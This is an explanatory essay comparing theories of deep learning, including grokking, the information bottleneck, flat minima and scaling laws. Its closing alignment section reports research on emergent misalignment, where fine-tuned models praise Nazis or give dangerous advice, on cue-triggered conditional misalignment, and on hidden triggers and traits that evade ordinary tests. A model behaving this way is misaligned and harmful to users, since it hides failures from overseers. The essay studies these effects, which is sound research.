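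The number of parameters that round to a prime correlates with grokking and double descent because neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a parameter has to reach 1.5 before it can round to a prime. In the grokking network, the parameters start near zero and grow later in training, when test accuracy also rises. In the double-descent example, the count also depends on the total number of parameters. The size of the parameters therefore explains the correlation, but Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that size would usefully explain the two effects themselves. Experiments that directly reduced the size of the parameters have shown that size does not fully explain grokking.

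The main reply is that artificial effects have often exposed general principles, and many of the examples come from Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves. Double descent led theorists to reconsider the role of memorization in learning and the rule that a model must be neither too simple nor too complex. Work on grokking revealed a numerical instability in softmax, the operation that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and led to a more stable version. It also encouraged researchers to look for gradual progress underlying sudden jumps in performance. Lottery tickets influenced methods for compressing networks and for fine-tuning only a few of their parameters.

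These examples fit the recommendation to look for broad lessons, but they make it harder to decide in advance which effects deserve attention. Few people would have expected a study of modular addition to improve softmax. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer that a noisy estimate of usefulness is still better than a random one, and that researchers and funders make such estimates all the time. That is reasonable advice for choosing projects, but not a good reason to excuse a theory from explaining a known counterexample. The edge of stability is arguably an edge case too, since it was found by training on the full dataset at each step, which engineers rarely do. Yet it showed that standard convergence proofs don't apply to ordinary learning rates.

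### What earns a place on the list

An observation is a strong candidate for the list if it holds in many settings, matters in practice and helps separate rival theories. Rare effects can still serve as checks, because a broad theory should not contradict them within its stated scope.

A theory of deep learning clearly has to explain why large networks don't overfit severely. This is true of many architectures, and image classifiers would be useless if they did overfit severely. The observation also helps rule out theories, since the random-label experiment eliminated explanations based on capacity alone. The Boolean experiment by Mingard and colleagues shows that a theory must also take the starting weights into account, because a theory that ignores them could not predict which of their networks would generalize.

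Double descent is a weaker candidate for an observation that a theory must explain, because it occurs in linear models as well as neural networks and ordinary regularization can remove it. It was once a good way to distinguish between theories, because it contradicted the belief that adding parameters must eventually make predictions worse. Linear regression and kernel methods now reproduce it, so a new theory of deep learning gains little support by doing the same, though double descent is still useful as a check.

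A theory of classifiers' representations must explain neural collapse, but a theory of deep learning in general need not. Neural collapse gives little help with generalization, because the standard explanation refers to the loss and weight decay but not to what the images show. It implies that a network that had memorized random labels should collapse as well. Neural collapse does count against using the fixed-kernel theory for trained classifiers, since internal representations hardly change in that theory. Its scope is also limited, because the class means must form a regular simplex. A regular simplex of 50,000 points needs 49,999 dimensions, so a language model with a vocabulary of that size and layers 10,000 units wide cannot form one.

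### What language models add

Breiman's first question changes for language models. By the refitted scaling law, each token contains about 2.6 bits that no model could predict. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need about 52 bits per parameter to memorize its training text, but a parameter usually has 32 or fewer. Since the model can memorize some passages but not the whole collection, how it learns so much from text it mostly sees once is a bigger puzzle than why it doesn't memorize everything.

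Language models also learn without any change to their parameters. Given a few examples of a new task in the prompt, a model can often continue the pattern, which researchers call in-context learning. Part of the explanation is the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If "Mr Dursley" appears early in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mr". Simon and colleagues say the discovery of these circuits stimulated theoretical work on how they form. None of the lists in the table includes in-context learning as a separate item, although it is widespread, useful and hard to explain with a theory that covers only parameter changes.

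Simon and colleagues also mention that each layer of a large language model reduces a measure of error in predicting the next token by about the same factor. If every layer removed 10 percent of the remaining error, 24 layers would leave about 8 percent of the original. Another candidate is the advantage of Adam and Muon over plain stochastic gradient descent, which clearly matters in practice and which a theory that treats all optimizers alike cannot explain.

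Abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow call for more caution. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps, and the chance of getting each one right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent. The task's success rate then rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 percent, which looks like a jump even though the underlying skill improved steadily. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work that makes this point about language models and recommend checking whether such an effect is an artifact before trying to explain it.

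The older lists have a larger gap because they mostly concern new examples from the same source as the training data, while people routinely give language models requests unlike anything in that data. Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues, who found that training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. Even a perfect theory of test loss on the narrow task would not predict this broader misbehavior.

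## How to choose between rival theories

Several theories can explain the same observation, so a list of observations does not settle which theory to prefer. Some apparent rivals do not disagree, because researchers in different programmes often ask different questions about the same network.

### Levels of description

Simon and colleagues consider nearly all the programmes complementary. They liken learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. These three levels correspond roughly to the ones that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any computing system: its physical implementation, its algorithm, and what it computes.

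The network that adds modulo 113 can be described at each level. It gives the right sums, it computes them using positions on circles, and weight decay during training favored that method over memorizing. A generalization bound on its error would be compatible with all three descriptions. Work at one level can also help at another. Interpretability researchers found sine and cosine waves in such networks, which gave theorists a specific result to derive.

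A result at one level can contradict an assumption at another. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature is a direction in a network's internal activity and that a circuit occupies a limited set of the network's parts. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training to show when such assumptions hold. Where the assumptions fail, researchers would have to revise any account that depends on them.

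Two theories are rivals if they predict different results for the same measurement. The Clock and the Pizza are rivals as accounts of a single network, because only the Pizza predicts low scores for inputs on opposite sides of a circle. The two explanations of learning-rate transfer are also rivals, because only the one from Kosson and colleagues implies that an adjusted warmup schedule can largely replace μP. Assigning the theories to different levels would not remove either disagreement.

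### Seven criteria

| Criterion | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Success on new cases | Compare the predictions with results that nobody used to build the theory |
| Precision | See how narrow a range of results the theory allows |
| Scope | Count the architectures, datasets and training methods it covers without refitting |
| Few fitted quantities | Count the numbers it takes from the kind of result it is meant to predict |
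| Correct results under intervention | Change one thing, keep the rest fixed, and compare the effect with the predicted one |
| Usefulness | Compare what engineers achieve with the theory and without it |
| Stated limits | Check whether its failures fall outside the range announced beforehand |

Philosophers of science have proposed most of these criteria in some form. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn several of the philosophers' proposals into formulas and apply them to interpretability. They separate a theory's fit to the data its inventors had from its success on later data, much as engineers separate training loss from test loss.

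This measure of precision rewards a theory for making risky predictions. Suppose one theory predicts that a model's test loss will lie between 1 and 4 nats, and another predicts that it will lie between 1.9 and 2.1, with all values in each range equally likely. A result of 2.0 favors the second theory by a factor of 15, because its range is one fifteenth as wide. A result of 2.3 would refute the second theory but be consistent with the first.

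A theory can also become so flexible that no result could refute it. The philosopher Karl Popper objected to ad hoc hypotheses, which researchers add after a failed prediction to make a theory fit the experiment again, and which have no testable consequences of their own. Jeffares and van der Schaar extend this objection to narrow explanations of single effects, such as their mock theory of prime-valued weights. They also point out that we already have a perfect explanation of any network in the complete arithmetic of its activations, gradients and updates. This arithmetic predicts every result but provides no general principle.

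The physicist David Deutsch asks for explanations that are hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observations and subtracting its complexity. By this measure, an explanation is hard to vary if no small change raises its score. If both quantities are in bits, adding a clause that takes 10 bits to state raises the score only if it makes the observations more than 1,024 times as probable.

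Which theory is simpler depends on how one measures complexity. For sparse autoencoders, researchers usually count the active features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring the length of the whole description instead avoided unwanted splitting of features and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size. They still suspect that explanations based on sparse autoencoders are ad hoc, because some features hardly affect the model's output and so act as free parameters, and because researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason.

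Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value unification, meaning that a theory explains many observations together better than one at a time. Circuit research does poorly on this criterion because it usually treats each circuit separately and has few laws about which circuits will form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved. By contrast, Cagnetta and colleagues used the same two exponents to line up the loss curves for many context lengths.

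### The information bottleneck

The information-bottleneck theory was an unusually bold attempt to explain training, internal representations and generalization together. Its central quantity is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated each layer T as a summary of the input X that should help to predict the label Y. The best summary minimizes

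I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where the first term is the information kept about the input, the second is the information kept about the label, and β sets how much a bit about the label is worth.

They trained small networks with up to seven hidden layers on 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary inputs. A layer could therefore hold at most 12 bits about the input, while the input revealed only about 1 bit about the label. In a short first phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase, they lost information about the input, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called compression. (This is different from shortening the description of a network's parameters, as in the work on bounds.)

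They believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting. They argued that once the training error is small, the noise from random batches outweighs the average gradient. The weights then wander at random among solutions with low error and lose detail about the input that the task does not require. They were convinced that these observations were general.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested these claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the original result with the original code, then replaced the tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, with ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit. Information about the input now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. The same difference between tanh and ReLU networks appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and with other ways of estimating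 information.

Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to the method of measurement. Without added noise, the exact output of a tanh unit determines its input, so the true mutual information is generally infinite for continuous inputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby got finite values by dividing the outputs into 30 equal bins. Saxe and colleagues analysed a single unit that multiplies a bell-curve input by a weight and applies tanh. The table shows how much information about the input the binning method would measure for this unit.

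| Weight | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured information (bits) | 2.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

As the weight grows, more outputs fall into the two outermost bins, and the measured information approaches one bit, which is enough to identify which of the two an output is in. Growing weights can therefore produce a fitting phase followed by a compression phase even in a single unit. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero, but the information about the other half keeps rising with the weight.

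Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby needed some form of noise because, without it, mutual information cannot distinguish a simple function from a random one. They introduced it by binning the activations, but the bins are not part of the networks, and Saxe and colleagues found that the measured compression did not track generalization.

| | Generalized well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh network in the original experiment | Tanh network with 30 percent of the data |
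| Did not compress | ReLU network | Linear network with as many examples as inputs |

Compression did not need noisy training either. When Saxe and colleagues computed each gradient from the full training set, tanh networks still compressed and ReLU networks still did not. In another test, 70 of 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task. A linear network lost information about these inputs while it was learning from the other 30, so discarding irrelevant information did not require a second phase.

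Tishby (2018) nevertheless repeated the main claims in a tutorial that September. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) gave a more substantial defence in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*. They used estimators that adapt to the range of the activity, and found compression in networks with units whose output does not level off. But the amount varied greatly with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was correlated with generalization.

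Other results did not restore the general claim. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids the problem of arbitrary bins by studying quantized networks, whose units take only a limited set of values, so the information is finite and can be calculated exactly. It finds no compression in hidden layers with ReLU. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, calls the evidence on compression inconsistent.

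Experiments that changed the training noise and the activation function settled most of this dispute. Removing the noise from the gradients did not prevent compression, so the noise was not the cause, and compression disappeared with a different activation function, so it is not general. One strength of the theory is that its claims were definite enough to be proved wrong. The correlation in the last layer is still interesting, but it doesn't show that compression causes generalization.

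The broader idea that networks generalize by discarding irrelevant information is harder to refute. Simon and colleagues think something like it is probably true, and want to know how training brings it about. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the theory and reports compression with five activation functions. By the hard-to-vary standard, the new formulation should also predict something the old one could not, such as which of several networks will generalize best.

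### Flat minima

The second dispute is about whether networks generalize because training ends in a flat region of the loss. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima tend to generalize well. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) describes later evidence that training with large batches leads to sharper minima and worse test results.

A simple argument that flat minima generalize better is that the loss on new data resembles the training loss, but with its minimum slightly shifted. If the shift is 0.1 and the curvature is 1, the loss rises by ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005. With a curvature of 100, it rises by 0.5. Flat minima are also easier to find because they occupy more volume. A region that is twice as wide in each of 100 directions has about 10³⁰ times the volume.

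In 2017 Dinh and colleagues objected that sharpness depends on how one writes the function. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), they showed that changing the parametrization can make a flat minimum sharp without affecting the generalization gap. Suppose a network with two weights, f(x) = pqx, is trained on a single example, x = 1 with the correct answer 1, using the loss ½(pq − 1)². Wherever pq = 1, the loss is zero and the sharpness is p² + q². The weights (1, 1) give a sharpness of 2 and (100, 0.01) give about 10,000, but both compute the same function. ReLU networks can be rescaled in the same way.

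This refutes the claim that a network must be flat to generalize, at least when sharpness is measured in the usual way. Sharpness may still be informative about the minima that training reaches. With very small steps, p² − q² stays constant, so training that starts with balanced weights would not end at (100, 0.01).

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) responded to the objection in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* by modifying the measure so that such changes don't affect it. In the example, one could multiply the curvature along each weight by the square of that weight. The curvature along p is q², so the product is p²q², which equals 1 at every solution.

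But *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) finds that even the corrected measure, invariant sharpness, is a poor indicator of generalization in modern settings. The correlation was clearly positive in some restricted groups, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one combination of data augmentations, but not across all the models. It was much weaker for vision transformers. These results fit the earlier ranking tests, in which measures related to sharpness did well on average but none worked in every setting.

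Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds on the idea that flatness causes generalization. It searches for parameters whose close neighbours also have a low loss. Its success does not by itself confirm the idea, because the method could help for another reason.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three situations in two-layer networks. In the first, flatness provably implies generalization. In the second, some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, and algorithms that minimize sharpness fail. In the third, some of the flattest solutions also generalize badly, but the algorithms still find ones that generalize well. Flatness alone cannot explain that success, because it doesn't distinguish the good solutions from the bad ones.

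The original claim that flatness determines how well a network generalizes cannot be right, because flatness can change while the function the network computes stays the same. The corrected version has limited scope, since flatness correlates strongly with generalization only within narrower groups of models. Whether flatness helps generalization within those groups is still undecided, and deciding it would require a theory that states which data, architectures and starting weights it covers. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found both sharp and flat models that generalized perfectly on artificial tasks, and proposes interpreting sharpness through the complexity of the learned function.

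### The four kinds of theory compared

The ratings below are judgements about current work, including learning mechanics under effective theories.

| Criterion | Generalization bounds | Forecasts from fitted curves | Effective theories | Mechanistic accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on new cases | Mixed: cover new examples, but rank new networks unreliably | Mixed: GPT-4's loss fitted the curve, but many task scores do not | Mixed: the central flow tracks new runs, but only small ones | Mixed: small circuits handle unseen inputs, but other networks may use other methods |
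| Precision | Poor: most allow far more error than occurs | Good for average loss | Good where theorists can solve or simulate the equations | Mixed: close to exact in small networks, incomplete in language models |
| Scope | Good: most theorems allow any architecture and learning rule | Poor: constants depend on architecture, data and training method | Mixed: some regularities are widespread, but most solutions need simplifications | Poor: each account describes one trained network |
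| Few fitted quantities | Good: constants come from proofs, though the inputs include measured training error | Mixed: five constants summarize hundreds of runs | Good: some predictions need no fitting to the outcome | Mixed: five frequencies for addition, thousands of features for language |
| Correct results under intervention | Poor: many get the effect of some settings backwards | Mixed: they cover changes in size and data, but not in method | Good: sharpness follows the learning rate to its new threshold | Mixed: ablations find the parts involved, but can miss how they combine |
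| Usefulness | Poor: held-out tests are usually tighter | Good: companies use them to plan training | Mixed: engineers disagree about learning-rate transfer | Mixed: some tools help, but simple classifiers can do better |
| Stated limits | Good: each theorem lists its assumptions | Poor: a curve does not show where it will bend | Mixed: researchers found many limits by trial | Mixed: researchers report failures, but untested inputs may hide others |

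Adding up the ratings would not identify the best theory, because scope and precision have no common unit and the columns cover different questions. An engineer planning a training run can reasonably ignore a scaling law's poor scope if the run resembles earlier ones, but someone who wants to know why the curve is a power law can't.

### A fair contest

In *The Science of Deep Learning*, Yarin Gal (2015) complained about the lack of attempts to refute theories. He distinguished falsification from finding that a method fails. A method's failure refutes a hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicted success. He posted a draft of his own theory of dropout in recurrent networks and asked readers to suggest experiments that might disprove it.

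Jiang, Foret and colleagues took this much further with a contest at the 2020 NeurIPS conference (*NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, 2020). They invited researchers to submit complexity measures that would predict how well trained networks generalize. Entrants could tune their measures on four tasks, and the organizers held back four others for the final test (*Input margins can predict generalization too*, 2023). The networks within each task differed in settings such as depth, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. They had nearly the same training accuracy, so ranking them by generalization gap was equivalent to ranking them by test accuracy (*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, 2024).

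The score was the mutual information between a measure and the true gap, conditional on certain hyperparameters, so an entrant could not score well just by recording one of those hyperparameters, such as depth.

*Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020) describes an entry based on how stable a network's outputs are under added noise. One version was not the best of the entrants' measures on the tasks used for tuning, but it clearly beat the others on the hidden tasks overall, despite doing poorly on one of them.

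After the contest, other researchers tested a simpler method on the published networks. They measured each network's accuracy on artificially generated test examples, and this predicted generalization very well. *Input margins can predict generalization too* points out that the method does not connect generalization to any characteristic of the network. A contest scored only on accurate prediction can therefore reward a method that does not explain why networks generalize.

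The 2020 contest also began with networks that the organizers had already trained. A stricter contest would ask for predictions earlier. Jeffares and van der Schaar similarly recommend that researchers register their predictions in advance and share code and data.

1. The organizers publish the architectures, the data and the training code, but keep the exact settings secret.
2. Entrants submit programs that turn any settings into a prediction with a range of uncertainty. They also declare where their theory does not apply and how many training runs they used to build it.
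3. The organizers choose the settings, train several networks from different random starts, and score each entry by the probability it gave to the results.
4. They score simple baselines in the same way, such as a power law fitted to small runs or a guess that the outcome will match the nearest earlier experiment.

The settings should include interventions. Switching from tanh to ReLU or removing the noise from random batches would have tested the information-bottleneck theory in one round. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without changing its outputs would also have tested the usual measure of sharpness in one round. Entrants could still protect a weak theory by declaring most settings out of scope, so the organizers would have to publish each score with the share of settings the theory covered.

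Different programmes would need different questions. The organizers could compare bounds by how tightly they limit the test error, and theories of training by how well they predict the loss and sharpness at each step. Researchers with mechanistic accounts could predict what happens when the organizers remove part of a network. A simple baseline would assume that all parts of the same size matter equally.

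Scaling-law exponents would be a good subject for an early round. Simon and colleagues call predicting them from first principles a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws. Sharma and Kaplan's theory gives an exponent for model size, and Cagnetta and colleagues' theory gives one for dataset size, so each would need its own event. Entrants would have to fix in advance how they measure the dimension of the data or the correlations in the text, and the organizers how they estimate the exponent, including whether the fitted formula has a constant term.

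## What AI alignment would need from a theory

AI alignment is the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what people want. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that most current techniques work on this indirectly. Developers choose examples of good behaviour or reward the answers people prefer, and training turns these into parameters by a process nobody can yet trace. Systems that fit the same examples equally well may behave very differently in other situations.

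A model with two parameters can show this. Let f(x₁, x₂) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ be a score for written reports, where x₁ is a report's real quality and x₂ is the impression it makes on a hurried reader. The developers want the score to equal the real quality, and in all their data the two inputs happen to be equal. The parameter values (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both have zero training and test loss, so no test on data from the original source can tell the two models apart. But if a polished report is mostly wrong, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 9, the first model gives it a score of 1 and the second gives it 9. Gradient descent from (0, 0) would have ended at (0.5, 0.5), which also has zero loss on the original data and gives this report a score of 5.

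Rare failures are hard to find even when the data do come from the original source. Suppose a model behaves well unless a request contains a phrase that occurs once in a million requests. A test on 10,000 requests has a 1 percent chance of including the phrase, and reaching a 95 percent chance would take about 3 million requests. A service that handles 100 million requests daily would receive the phrase about 100 times a day.

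Alignment needs a theory that predicts what a system will do on inputs unlike its training data, including rare ones. Different goals can fit the same training data, so the theory also has to identify which of them the system has acquired. A goal here means whatever the system's behaviour tends to bring about across situations. It would be most useful to know this before training, and finding out after release may be too late.

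### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found it in 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to 48 preregistered questions. When Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone could not be the cause.

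Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon found the effect in other settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each dataset of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching datasets of correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect is not simply a loss of safety training. The effect also appeared when they trained a model by reinforcement learning, giving it only a score for each wrong answer.

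No theory predicted this. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. The usual measurements would not have warned them either. The fine-tuned model responded to new coding requests as it had been trained to, so its test loss could be low, a generalization bound could hold and a scaling law could fit while the model recommended crimes to people who asked about something else.

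### Personas or proximity

The leading explanation is that the model has already learned representations of malicious characters from human writing, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens them. Wang and colleagues looked for such representations with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. They tested the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. One of these seemed to represent a toxic persona. Adding it to the original model's internal activity produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features in four open models, and retrieved stories about villains and domination.

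Nadaf looked for the structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. A few directions in its internal activity separated a reckless speaker from a cautious one in four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The experiment shows that fine-tuning depends on these directions, but it does not explain why training on a narrow behaviour causes broader misalignment.

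Li and colleagues think that talk of an evil persona obscures a more ordinary kind of generalization. They took 822 prompts from real conversations and measured how far each lay from the average of the training prompts inside the model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the nearest prompts tended to draw the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from advice to code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half.

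This is the closest anyone has come to a prediction, though it is weaker than it sounds. Li and colleagues report the best-performing layer for each combination and correlate averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. Their measure also ranks prompts for a dataset already known to cause harm, and does not predict whether a new dataset will. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activity on single questions before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in later alignment scores.

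Their evidence against personas is mixed too. When Li and colleagues instructed four models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different. But in one model it was −0.66, about as strong as after fine-tuning. Transferring directions between models gives better evidence. One model trained on bad medical advice gave 4.5 percent misaligned answers. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent. Nadaf found that misaligned models share a direction, but those models had all trained on advice. Li and colleagues also found close agreement among models of that kind, so what looks like a shared persona may partly be a shared format.

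*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the further possibility that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve its other characters, which could distinguish this explanation from the toxic-persona account. If the assistant still turned harmful, such damage could not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

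None of these accounts yet explains why models learn the broad lesson rather than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules, and no run fitted the bad advice as well as the others while staying clearly better aligned. They cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. A good task for a theory of training would be to derive this inductive bias from the data and the learning rule.

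### Exceptions that standard tests miss

Wang and colleagues suppressed the effect with only 200 harmless examples, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that such repairs can hide the problem instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked the usual questions with and without an instruction to fill in a code template.

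| Insecure code in the training mixture | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with code template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

A model fine-tuned on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code had the same weakness. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course data, which had seemed harmless in the original study, was misaligned when a prompt mentioned educational purposes.

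Such a fault would barely affect an average over ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 resembles the cue and a quarter of the answers to those requests are harmful, the fault produces one harmful answer per 4,000 requests.

Superficial features of the data can mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in answer length caused most of the almost immediate improvement that a misaligned model seemed to show after a few aligned examples. When the lengths were matched, the models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned. Nadaf's own fine-tuned models did not reproduce the original contrast, since those trained on the educational version gave harmful answers at least as often as those trained on plain insecure code.

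Developers also cannot always find the cause of a model's behaviour by reading its training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned model that generated sequences of numbers. The researchers deleted every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned.

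### From data to learned structure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues favour singular learning theory, one of three research programmes that aim to supply the missing theory. They want to know how patterns in the data become structures inside the model, and how those structures determine its behaviour in new situations. Their main worry follows from the theory's trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose the behaviour developers want fits the training data better than anything else, but involves thousands of rules and exceptions. A shortcut that obeys most of the rules may be much simpler. In the earlier comparison of two solutions, a Bayesian learner preferred the simpler, less accurate one until it had seen about 43,000 examples. If the simpler solution is the shortcut, developers may not get the behaviour they want even if they specify it perfectly.

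Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers approached a simple solution first and a more complex one later, in the order that the Bayesian theory suggests. The simple solution generalized and the complex one relied on memorization, so the simpler solution is not always the dangerous one. They want to turn such results into patterning, their term for the practical skill of designing data to produce a chosen internal structure.

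They acknowledge that the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training is still a conjecture. They name reinforcement learning as a further challenge, because the model's actions then change the data it learns from. One attempt to find a geometric cause of emergent misalignment has failed. Nadaf measured whether the loss is unusually flat along the persona directions, which would explain why so little training moves a model so far along them. The loss instead curved upward in the ordinary way, and more steeply than along random directions. This removes one simple way singular learning theory might have explained the effect, but it does not refute the theory, which concerns the whole neighbourhood of a solution.

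### Estimating rare behaviour

To address rare failures, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, proposes heuristic arguments in place of worst-case proofs like those of Gross and colleagues. A heuristic argument starts from the assumption that quantities are independent and is revised when someone points out a connection. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, the first estimate is that both fail together once in a million. If someone then shows that half of the first safeguard's failures also defeat the second, the estimate becomes one in 2,000. Such estimates carry no guarantee, but they can take account of a network's structure without requiring a search for every failure.

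Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for this purpose in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The methods estimated how often small transformers would produce a given token when that output was too rare to find by random sampling. One group of methods searched for inputs that would trigger the token, then corrected the estimate for the bias this introduced. The other group fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to the rare case. Both groups did better than random sampling. The search methods did best, although extrapolation is closer to the center's long-term aim.

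These methods are hard to apply to alignment because they need a formal description of the inputs and of the output to be avoided. A single token is easy to specify, but nobody can write down the distribution of everything people will ask a model next year, or a formula for a harmful answer, so an excellent estimate could still be about the wrong inputs. The work also does not explain how the trained network came to have its rare behaviour.

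### A foundation for interpretability

Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to help with safety by giving regulators the variables they need to describe the technology they regulate, and by showing where interpretability researchers' assumptions about features and circuits hold.

Work on emergent misalignment would benefit from a theory that predicted when two datasets would produce the same misalignment direction. A developer who removes such a direction assumes that it plays the same part in every model. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this assumption was wrong and removing the direction made a model worse, a mistake the theory would have prevented.

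The programme's best result of this kind so far is the derivation of the sine and cosine waves in modular arithmetic, which is still far from predicting a persona. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics alone is too low-level to answer questions about meaning. Lawrence Chan objects that it cannot serve as an auditing tool. His objection is weaker if the theory only has to show which auditing methods can be trusted, rather than do the auditing itself, but nobody has done that for a language model either.

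### If each standard were fully met

The four standards would each give alignment something, even in a world where researchers had met them completely.

| Standard | What alignment would gain | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proven limits on error | A guaranteed maximum rate of failure on new cases from a known source | Cases from other sources, and the identity of the failures that the limit allows |
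| Forecasts of training results | Warning before training that a model will reach a dangerous level of ability | Behaviour that nobody thought to measure, and the goal behind a good score |
| Approximate laws of training | Knowledge of which solutions a dataset and learning rule favour | A translation from statistics into behaviour that people care about, and the exceptions to the typical case |
| Accounts of learned algorithms | A description of what one model computes, which could cover inputs that nobody has tried | Knowledge before training, and an account of the next model |

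A law that predicts average loss would not reveal a dangerous exception, even if the law were extremely accurate. Suppose it predicted a model's loss to within 0.001 nats per token, and a hidden trigger raised the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million. The trigger would change the average by 0.000005 nats, 200 times less than the law's error. A proven limit on the failure rate has a similar weakness. A guarantee of at most one failure in a million requests still permits 100 failures a day in the service described above, and an attacker who knows the trigger can cause as many as they like.

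A complete mechanistic account comes closest to the requirements, because it could show how a scoring model would treat a polished but wrong report before anyone submits one. Researchers are also further from meeting this standard for large models than any other. A complete theory of training would be more useful to developers who want to prevent a model from learning a bad solution. The two would work best together, since researchers could use a mechanistic account of a trained model to check the training theory's predictions.

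### Whether tests and targeted tools are enough

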